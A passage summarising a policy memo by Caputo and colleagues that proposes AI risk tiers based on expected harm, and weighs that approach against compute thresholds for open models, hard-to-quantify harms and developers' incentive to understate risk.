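A developer would forecast the tier before training, then check it during training, before release and whenever the threat changes. The forecast would still use compute, along with data and the model's design, but later evidence could change the tier. This would handle open models better than a fixed threshold does. Caputo and colleagues would not assign an extremely capable system a lower tier because of safeguards that anyone can remove.

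The approach works less well for several of the harms above. Caputo and colleagues think it is hard to quantify damage to fundamental rights, as in the hiring case, or the severity of losing control of a system. For weapons advice, the estimate also depends on how many people want to attack and how skilled they are. A company can't easily find that out, so the memo suggests that government institutes supply the information.

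A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to understate its risk, estimating 0.3 percent instead of 0.6, and an inspector would have trouble proving the estimate wrong. Compute is harder to understate. Caputo and colleagues want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they suggest outside auditors, though they expect some companies to cut corners anyway. Expected harm is therefore a better basis for deciding how strict a developer's safeguards should be than for deciding which developers the law covers. A law could use compute or a listed use to decide who must estimate expected harm, and use that estimate to decide how strict their safeguards must be.
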